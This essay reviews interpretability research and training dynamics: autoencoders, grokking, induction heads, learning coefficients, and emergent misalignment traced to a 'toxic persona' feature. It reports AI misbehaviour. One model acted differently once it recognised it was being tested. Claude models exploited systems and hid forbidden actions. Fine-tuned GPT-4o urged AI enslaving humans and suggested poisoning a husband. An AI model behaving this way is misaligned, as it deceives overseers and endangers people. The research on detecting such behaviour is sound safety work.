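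A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … dₘ, usually many more than there are neurons, and rewrites each set of activations x as a mixture of a few of them:

reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The strengths f are never negative. In the standard version, training lowers

|x − reconstruction|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

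The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a single feature of true strength s is active and its direction has length 1. The activation f that minimises (s − f)² + λf is then s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, which avoids this shrinkage but still loses weak features.

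A low value of this objective means that a few directions can approximate the activations, but not necessarily that the network uses those directions.

### Finding meaning in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many places that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because its main methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The danger of testing many things at once applies to autoencoders. If researchers check 131,000 features for a link to some behaviour, and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing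 by luck, about 131 will pass even if none has a real connection to it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) was an early test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. It could do no better than guess on new pictures, yet some methods produced much the same maps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels.

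The maps that failed looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without using the classifier.

Heap and colleagues did a similar test on autoencoders in 2025. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to several billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which texts would activate the feature. In many settings, these scores and the usual measures of reconstruction quality were close to the same for random and trained networks.

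An autoencoder can find real features in a random network because the network still receives real text. The token "cat" produces different activations from the token "dog", so a feature that responds to "cat" is a true finding about the activations, but it comes from the input rather than from training. The features of random networks tended to be simple ones of this kind, while trained networks also had more abstract features. So the result does not show that every autoencoder feature is an illusion, but it does mean that a high average score for the descriptions is no evidence that the network learned the features, which is what a developer wants to know.

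### Different dictionaries for the same network

If an autoencoder recovered the network's own features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features whose directions matched most closely across runs. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features had a good match in another run.

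Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty learned features that matched more consistently across starting points than those that keep a fixed number of features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. A developer may still find that an unmatched feature detects flattery well. But the absence of a flattery feature from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no such feature, since training from another starting point might have found it.

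Dictionaries also leave a good deal out. Researchers measure how much by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. He thought outsiders missed this because papers reported the change in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last reductions in loss take by far the most computation. Autoencoders have improved since, but at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team still saw no sign that the error was going away.

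### Two laboratories change their priorities

That team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. It hoped that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe. In March 2025, it reported that ordinary probes on the raw activations were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than classifiers built from autoencoder features. The test included disguised requests unlike those in the training data. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly.

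In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and decided to judge methods by how well they solve specific problems on current models. The team blamed its slow progress with autoencoders on having measured reconstruction error when nobody knew what level of error would be good enough. It still recommends autoencoders for discovering things researchers didn't expect, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks it is better to build a dataset for it and fit a probe.

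Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction associated with this recognition by comparing the activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the direction from the activations while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Features from autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler method. The Google DeepMind team points out that it is hard to confirm in such experiments that the behaviour changed because the recognition was suppressed and not because of some side effect of tampering with the model.

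Anthropic's own interpretability team had also aimed for a complete understanding of networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude models have done things that need investigating, such as exploiting real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and the cause often depends on what the model was representing at the time. Another is that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning is becoming less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect behaviour in new situations, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

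The two decisions differ as evidence of how well ambitious interpretability has worked. Nanda's team said it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Lindsey's reasons concern what Anthropic needs now, and they would hold even if the older programme had been going well. Both laboratories still study the insides of models, but they now aim for less understanding. That may be enough for training if a developer only needs to detect one unwanted behaviour.

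The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, estimates which words the activity at a middle layer is making the model more likely to say. This gives a rough list of the concepts the model is representing. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" before answering "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy text positions were distorting the averages used to compute the lens. Their version groups similar activations, discards the groups that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It finds intermediate steps like "Texas" more reliably. Questions with a known intermediate step make a good test because researchers can tell when the tool is wrong.

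### The claim that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the original evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, McGrath's company, which sells interpretability tools.

His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had made sense. He kept the size and training data the same but added modern changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, the small ones should have packed unrelated things together to save space.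 Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron handling many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each.

For language models, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An automated study he began at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools as well as newer models. For example, one neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses because the tool looked only at the preceding text. He then noticed that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

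He explains much of the rest by how neurons develop during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each use grew out of the one before, though they look unrelated to anyone who sees the neuron only after training.

This explanation is plausible, but with enough ingenuity a person can find a connection between almost any two uses, and Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing. A fairer test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do on text the describer hasn't seen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using descriptions written by AI agents. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.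 Random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages that activate a Colorado neuron from most of it. A second test was more demanding because the description had to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted activations, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only for strong activations.

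Tigges and colleagues also kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the model they studied and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but it is larger than it looks by Bushnaq's measure. According to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, a 2.9% higher loss would put Chinchilla level with a model trained with about a quarter of the computation. The Qwen model may follow a different curve, but the weak activations that the descriptions leave out probably matter for some of its abilities.

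### Objections to the claim

*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, relays responses that *MIT Technology Review* collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

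Potts's criticism has weakened since October, because Goodfire has published systematic tests. Hilton's is harder to answer. His figure is a judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure the share of a network that people understand. But 90% and 0.01% can both be reasonable, because knowing what a neuron does takes much less understanding than knowing how the network arrives at an answer.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives an idea of the gap. This group repeated Goodfire's measurement on 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of each, a reader would still have to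 work out how 286,000 neurons combined to produce one word.

The dispute about superposition may have a simpler solution, which is that it occurs in only some parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not in the neurons. She argues that the total needs more compression because it carries information between all the layers, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers can read neurons directly but will still need other methods for the information passed between layers.

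Cammarata attributes the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to a failure to learn properly. If he is right, they are a symptom of poor training, and an engineer who had understood this in 2015 might have fixed the architecture sooner. In practice, engineers changed the architecture to help deep networks learn, and the neurons became readable as a side effect, so understanding the neurons did not lead to the better training.

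### What a tool must show before a developer acts on it

Before changing a training run because of a tool's output, a developer should check whether the tool would have given the same output even if the explanation were wrong. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative and stating how uncertain it is. The alternative can be a random network, but for training, a model that differs only in the suspected cause is often better. If a feature supposedly came from a batch of flattering conversations, it should be missing or weaker in a model trained without them. It should also reappear when researchers refit the tool from a different random start.

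The tool should then predict something that a simpler method would not. Probes detect harmful requests better than autoencoders do, and reading a sample of the training data might work better than either. The most direct test is an intervention. If a feature causes flattery, suppressing it should reduce flattery and leave other abilities mostly intact. But a feature may matter even if removing it changes little, because networks can partly compensate when researchers disable a component. A tool that passes on a finished model needs to be checked again during training, when its readings can drift as the weights change, and whenever the developer uses a probe's score as a reward.

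How accurate an interpretability tool has to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million training documents are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of the harmful ones but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9,500 harmful documents and 499,500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged documents will be harmful. A developer with plenty of data might delete everything the probe flagged and lose only about 5% of the collection. A probe with the same error rates would be useless for deciding when to halt an expensive training run.

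A tool can be much less accurate and still be useful if it only suggests what to test. A developer who finds a possible flattery feature can write some prompts that invite flattery and look at the answers, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. This check does not work for behaviour that a model hides during tests, as Sonnet 4.5 partly did, which is also where developers most need a tool. The nearest substitute is to try the tool on models with a known flaw. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. Success in such an exercise is good evidence that a tool can find a planted flaw, though flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find.

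## What the loss curve hides about how abilities form

Researchers usually apply interpretability tools to a finished network, when it is too late to change the training run. They can also apply them to a series of checkpoints and watch a circuit form. This takes more work, but it can reveal things that studying only the finished network can't. For example, a finished network may contain structures that it needed early in training and no longer uses. A developer would want to know whether looking inside a network gives useful information sooner than the loss and ordinary tests do, and whether acting on that information makes the model better.

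### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues described what they called grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

Their network, a one-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

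The network had learned to place the numbers on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, it computes the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but at a single frequency some wrong answers come very close. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If they all count equally, an answer that is wrong by 8 does well at some frequencies but badly overall:

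| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

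They then turned the explanation into two progress measures, which are numbers that track a circuit as it forms. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circular algorithm improves. The excluded loss removes the five frequencies and measures how well the network still does on its training pairs. It is low while the network can answer them from memory. Applied to earlier checkpoints, the measures divided training into three phases:

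| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | The circular algorithm gradually takes over on the training pairs |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | The network loses what remains of the memorised answers |

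The sudden improvement followed about 8,000 passes of gradual change. Weight decay seems to have driven this change by favouring small weights, because the circular algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and without weight decay or some other form of regularisation it never happened.

A developer who gave up after 9,000 passes because the network hadn't improved on new pairs would have discarded a network that had nearly finished learning. The restricted loss would have been a good reason to continue, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had already trained the network to the end and found its five frequencies. They also say that their measures can't predict when the jump will come. Using more training pairs was an easier remedy, since a network with enough of them improved on old and new pairs at the same time.

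The measures may not work on other networks either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a kind of lottery that starts with the random initial weights. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention use far more frequencies than transformers do, and changing the hyperparameters can change the circuit. The best measure also depends on the arithmetic operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies is a good indicator of progress in addition, but that whether sines or cosines dominate is a better one in multiplication.

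The general explanation has held up better than the particular measures. Varma and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that if grokking is a contest between memorising and a more efficient algorithm, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. They then observed this effect, which nobody had seen before. However, Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have not shown that the numerical findings apply to the pretraining of language models, which uses much more data and makes far fewer passes through it.

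### Induction heads and learning from context

Language models also change suddenly during training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training to study how they came to use information from earlier in a text. They traced part of this ability to a circuit called an induction head. If the current token has appeared before, the head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, it raises the probability of "Dursley" after "Mrs" because "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared.

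The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form it. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each token. The later head uses this information to find the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token.

Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew to about 0.4, so the extra context made the correct token roughly 1.5 times as likely. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, but the overall loss showed only a small bump.

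Induction heads and learning from context may have appeared together because of a common cause. Perhaps the models had just learned to pass information between layers, which would help with many things besides induction. So the researchers changed the architecture to let a single attention head combine information about a token and its predecessor. One-layer models then learned from context, which they had not done before, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. In small models consisting only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training also removed almost all of the learning from context. The researchers had no removal experiments for their largest models, where the evidence was mostly timing.

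In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and distinguished induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. They found that function vector heads matter more when a model has to learn a task from a few examples, and that some of them start out as induction heads. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because Olsson and colleagues measured the general benefit of a longer text, not performance on particular tasks. But a developer who tracked induction heads to forecast how well the finished model would learn new tasks would be tracking the wrong heads.

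A sudden change in behaviour can also come from gradual changes inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads took up induction gradually, and their combined effect changed behaviour sharply. Monitoring for an abrupt change in a single component might miss this. They also report that in some artificial tasks, networks learned to use context and later lost the ability while the training loss was still falling. A developer who wanted the ability would then do better to stop training early or change the regularisation, but would see no reason to do so in the loss.

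It is harder to see how knowledge of induction heads would reduce the compute needed for pretraining. In large models, these heads finish forming within the first 1% or 2% of training, so making them form earlier would save very little unless it also helped the model learn other things.

### Breakthroughs that disappear in the average

Forming induction heads also makes some of a model's predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the *Harry Potter* passage, a model with induction heads gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before they formed, because it predicts "Dursley" again. The average loss still falls because other predictions improve by more. A smooth average could therefore hide many sudden changes, as the stepwise learning of linear networks also suggests.

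Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method to look for them without deciding in advance which skills to test. It breaks the loss down by example and also by direction in the space of weights. For a single example, the change in loss along one direction is approximately

slope of the loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it

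with a correction for curvature. Suppose the slopes in two directions are −3 and 2, and a training step moves the weights by 0.1 along each. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, but an observer of the total sees only a fall of 0.1. The method follows each direction separately and then groups examples whose losses change at the same time. It uses the directions in which the loss is most sharply curved, after discarding those along which the network merely swings back and forth.

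The researchers tested the new method on a transformer with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When the researchers grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, they could separate hundreds digits from thousands digits but could not isolate the digits that required carrying. In the best group for carrying, 51% of the digits involved it, compared with 97% with the new method. About 36% of the groups also showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already levelled off.

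In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. This result is more open to interpretation because the researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at typical examples.

Sudden jumps can also come from the way people score a test. Suppose a model has to get ten tokens right to earn a point, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. Its chance of a fully correct answer then goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement looks like a breakthrough. Barez and colleagues think this explains some reported leaps in ability but not all, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples.

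If hidden breakthroughs are common in large models, developers could use them to choose when to introduce new data or change the learning rate. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest both uses but did not test them. Their method needs very frequent checkpoints and a curvature calculation that takes a lot of compute. They also chose the directions using checkpoints from the whole run, and an engineer partway through a run would not yet have the later ones. Regular tests of individual skills would take much less compute, though they would miss skills that nobody had thought of.

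### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory offers a way to detect internal changes without knowing what the network is learning. It is a branch of statistics, developed largely by Sumio Watanabe, for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function. Its central approximation is

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, log is the natural logarithm, and the loss is the average per example. The formula compares regions of possible weights. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, favouring those that fit the data. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability, so a region is more probable if its loss is low or if its learning coefficient, λ, is small.

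λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. Suppose a network has one weight and its loss is w². To keep the loss below a limit ε, the weight must stay within √ε of zero, or ε to the power ½. If the loss is w⁴, the weight must stay within ε to the power ¼. The exponents, ½ and ¼, are the values of λ. Making the limit 10,000 times stricter shrinks the allowed range by a factor of 100 in one case and only 10 in the other, so w⁴ leaves much more room for good solutions. Sharpness is a poorer guide here because it can't tell w⁴ from w⁶. Both have zero curvature at the bottom.

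*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives values for a small network that has to store six features in two numbers. One solution arranges five of the features in a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six in a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Putting these values into the formula gives:

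| Training examples | Free energy of the pentagon | Free energy of the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 400 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The formula favors the simpler pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon above around 445, because the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for precision grows only with its logarithm. The exact switching point is unreliable because the formula omits smaller terms, but the formula shows how gradually adding data could produce a sudden change of solution.

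*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that the theory predicts a preference for solutions with a lower λ. Researchers have to test how closely real training follows the theory, because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning and a training step is not the same as an extra example.

They do so with the local learning coefficient, which applies λ to the neighbourhood of a network's current weights. In practice, a program samples nearby weights to estimate how quickly the loss rises. The result depends partly on how far it searches. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the search has to be wide enough to cover the region around the current solution but narrow enough to exclude neighbouring solutions.

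Hoogland and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), found that the estimated λ changed in step with recognisable stages in small transformers' development. Barez and colleagues describe a more detailed study by Wang and others, who estimated λ separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads that memorised many common word combinations tended to have higher values than heads that followed a simple rule such as induction. The researchers also used the estimates to find a circuit that nobody had described before.

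But nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened. Estimating it for individual parts of a network takes a lot of compute, and a developer cannot tell from a change in λ whether the model has learned something useful or harmful. For now, λ is more useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine than for deciding how to change a run.

### Changing when a structure forms

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in training to control the growth of an internal structure. They trained versions of BERT, an early Google language model that learns by filling in missing words in text. In these models, some attention heads come to focus on grammatical relations. For example, when the model predicts the missing word in "builds ugly ___", one head may attend to the verb and another to the adjective.

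This pattern appeared abruptly in all three ordinary runs, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Scores on a grammar test improved shortly afterwards. This order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible, but across 25 finished BERT models, the researchers found no relation between how closely a model's attention followed grammar and how well it did on the test.

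To settle the matter, they changed what the network trained on:

new loss = ordinary loss + penalty × attention to grammatically related words

A positive penalty suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. They trained three networks for each setting. The grammar test asks which of two sentences is correct, so guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the ordinary loss, without the penalty:

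| Attention pattern | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Networks without the pattern were worse at grammar and had a higher loss, which is good evidence that the pattern, or something closely tied to it, matters for learning grammar. But the penalty discourages a network from attending to related words for any purpose, so some of the damage may have had little to do with grammar. These networks still did better than guessing, and apparently handled some of the test in other ways.

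Promoting the pattern was even worse for overall quality. It helped early in training, but these networks ended with the highest loss and no clear gain in grammar. After 100,000 steps, they averaged 0.59 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary networks. A developer who had seen that the pattern came before grammatical ability might well have encouraged it, which would have made the model worse.

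Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another useful strategy, using words from all over the text regardless of grammar. When they suppressed the pattern, this strategy emerged at around step 6,000. So they tried suppressing the pattern only briefly, to let the network learn from distant words first. Once they stopped suppressing it, the grammatical pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run.

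This is a rare case in which researchers used knowledge of a network's internal development to design a better training schedule, but the benefit was small and temporary. The loss at 100,000 steps was 0.02 lower, which somewhat overstates the advantage because the researchers had chosen 3,000 steps for giving the lowest loss at 100,000. By 300,000 steps the two losses were the same, so a developer with enough computing power for the longer run would have gained nothing lasting from the method. It also required extra work, since a separate program had to mark the grammatical relations in all of the Wikipedia text used for training.

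The experiments on timing may be more useful. Removing the penalty at around step 6,000, while the other strategy was emerging, gave worse results on every measure than removing it earlier or later. If that holds more widely, developers should avoid changing the data or settings in the middle of an internal transition. Similarly, according to Barez and colleagues, Achille and others found that poor-quality data caused permanent weaknesses early in training but not later. But Chen and colleagues tested only one kind of change, in a small model whose training they had already altered, and nobody knows how much damage a routine change of data would do in a large model.

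Their results are also evidence against encouraging structures in a network just because people can interpret them. They cite Leavitt and Morcos, who controlled how selectively neurons responded to particular classes of image. Selective neurons are easier to interpret, but selectivity often made the network perform worse. A follow-up study found that networks needed selectivity only briefly, early in training.

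### Acting on what the measurements show

Few researchers have changed a training run because of a signal from inside the network, and none has published a complete system for doing so at scale. The closest example is probably Moonshot AI's automatic limit on attention scores in Kimi K2. But the limit was meant to keep training stable, and it didn't show the engineers which abilities were forming.

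Other work is still far from practical use, including one proposal for deciding when to stop training. In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) tracked the average activity of four layers in image networks and combined two measures of how that activity changed over time into a stability index. They suggest that when the index stops fluctuating, training may be close to finished, even if accuracy is still rising slightly. If so, developers could skip the last part of a run. However, they trained each of the nine combinations of network and dataset only once and never used the index to stop a run. They couldn't have done so with this version, because it rescales each value using the highest and lowest values from the whole run, which aren't known until the run ends.

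Bruijns and colleagues got a more concrete result by changing the order of the training data. In their 2026 work, as described by Barez and colleagues, they trained a model on one task before another and found that the model's circuits for the two tasks were more separate. Later refusal training could then target one task more precisely. Because the researchers fixed the order beforehand, this is evidence that the order of the data can shape a network's internal structure, but not that monitoring the structure during training is worthwhile.

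Developers can also forecast abilities without looking inside the model, so internal signals need to improve on those forecasts. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a task, measured how much sooner the ability appeared, and used this to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Van der Wal and colleagues compared language models that differed only in their random seeds and found that abilities usually appeared at similar stages, although a few runs were very different. A developer who has already trained a similar model can therefore guess roughly when to expect a transition. An internal signal would be most valuable in the unusual runs, where that guess fails.

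Researchers could test this by starting three copies of a run from the same checkpoint. They would change the data in the first copy when an internal measure indicated that a transition was over, make the same change in the second at a step chosen from previous runs, and leave the schedule alone in the third. The internal measure would be worth using if the first copy did best with the same total compute.

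## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

A training run with a steadily falling loss can still produce a model that behaves in ways its makers never intended. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, found an example by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The data did not label the code as insecure or mention anything except programming. Afterwards, the model told people that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze.

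According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave malicious answers to a selection of harmless questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. So even specialists did not expect a simple dataset and a standard procedure to have this effect.

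In control experiments, a model trained on the same requests with secure answers behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure answers but with requests in which users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The misaligned model refused harmful requests much more often than a model fine-tuned to stop refusing them, but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

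In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the training loss with the harmfulness of the resulting answers for several models and datasets. In most cases, a lower loss went with more misalignment, so a developer who chose the run with the lowest loss would often have chosen the most harmful model. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on a dataset of risky financial advice, but found no run that behaved much better while fitting the data equally well.

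Ordinary behavioural tests can miss the problem too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the educational control with a newer model, GPT-4.1, which did become misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The fine-tuned model passed the standard questions, but when told to put its answers into a code template, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

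### A villain inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause inside GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding its direction to the activations while the model ran.

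The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

This suggests why a lower loss can accompany worse behaviour. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely to give someone insecure code without a warning, so making the villain more active lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. The model then also picks up the villain's other habits, much as McGrath's arithmetic model picks up the pirate's voice. This is probably only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*,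 reports that some other features became less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them could restore good behaviour.

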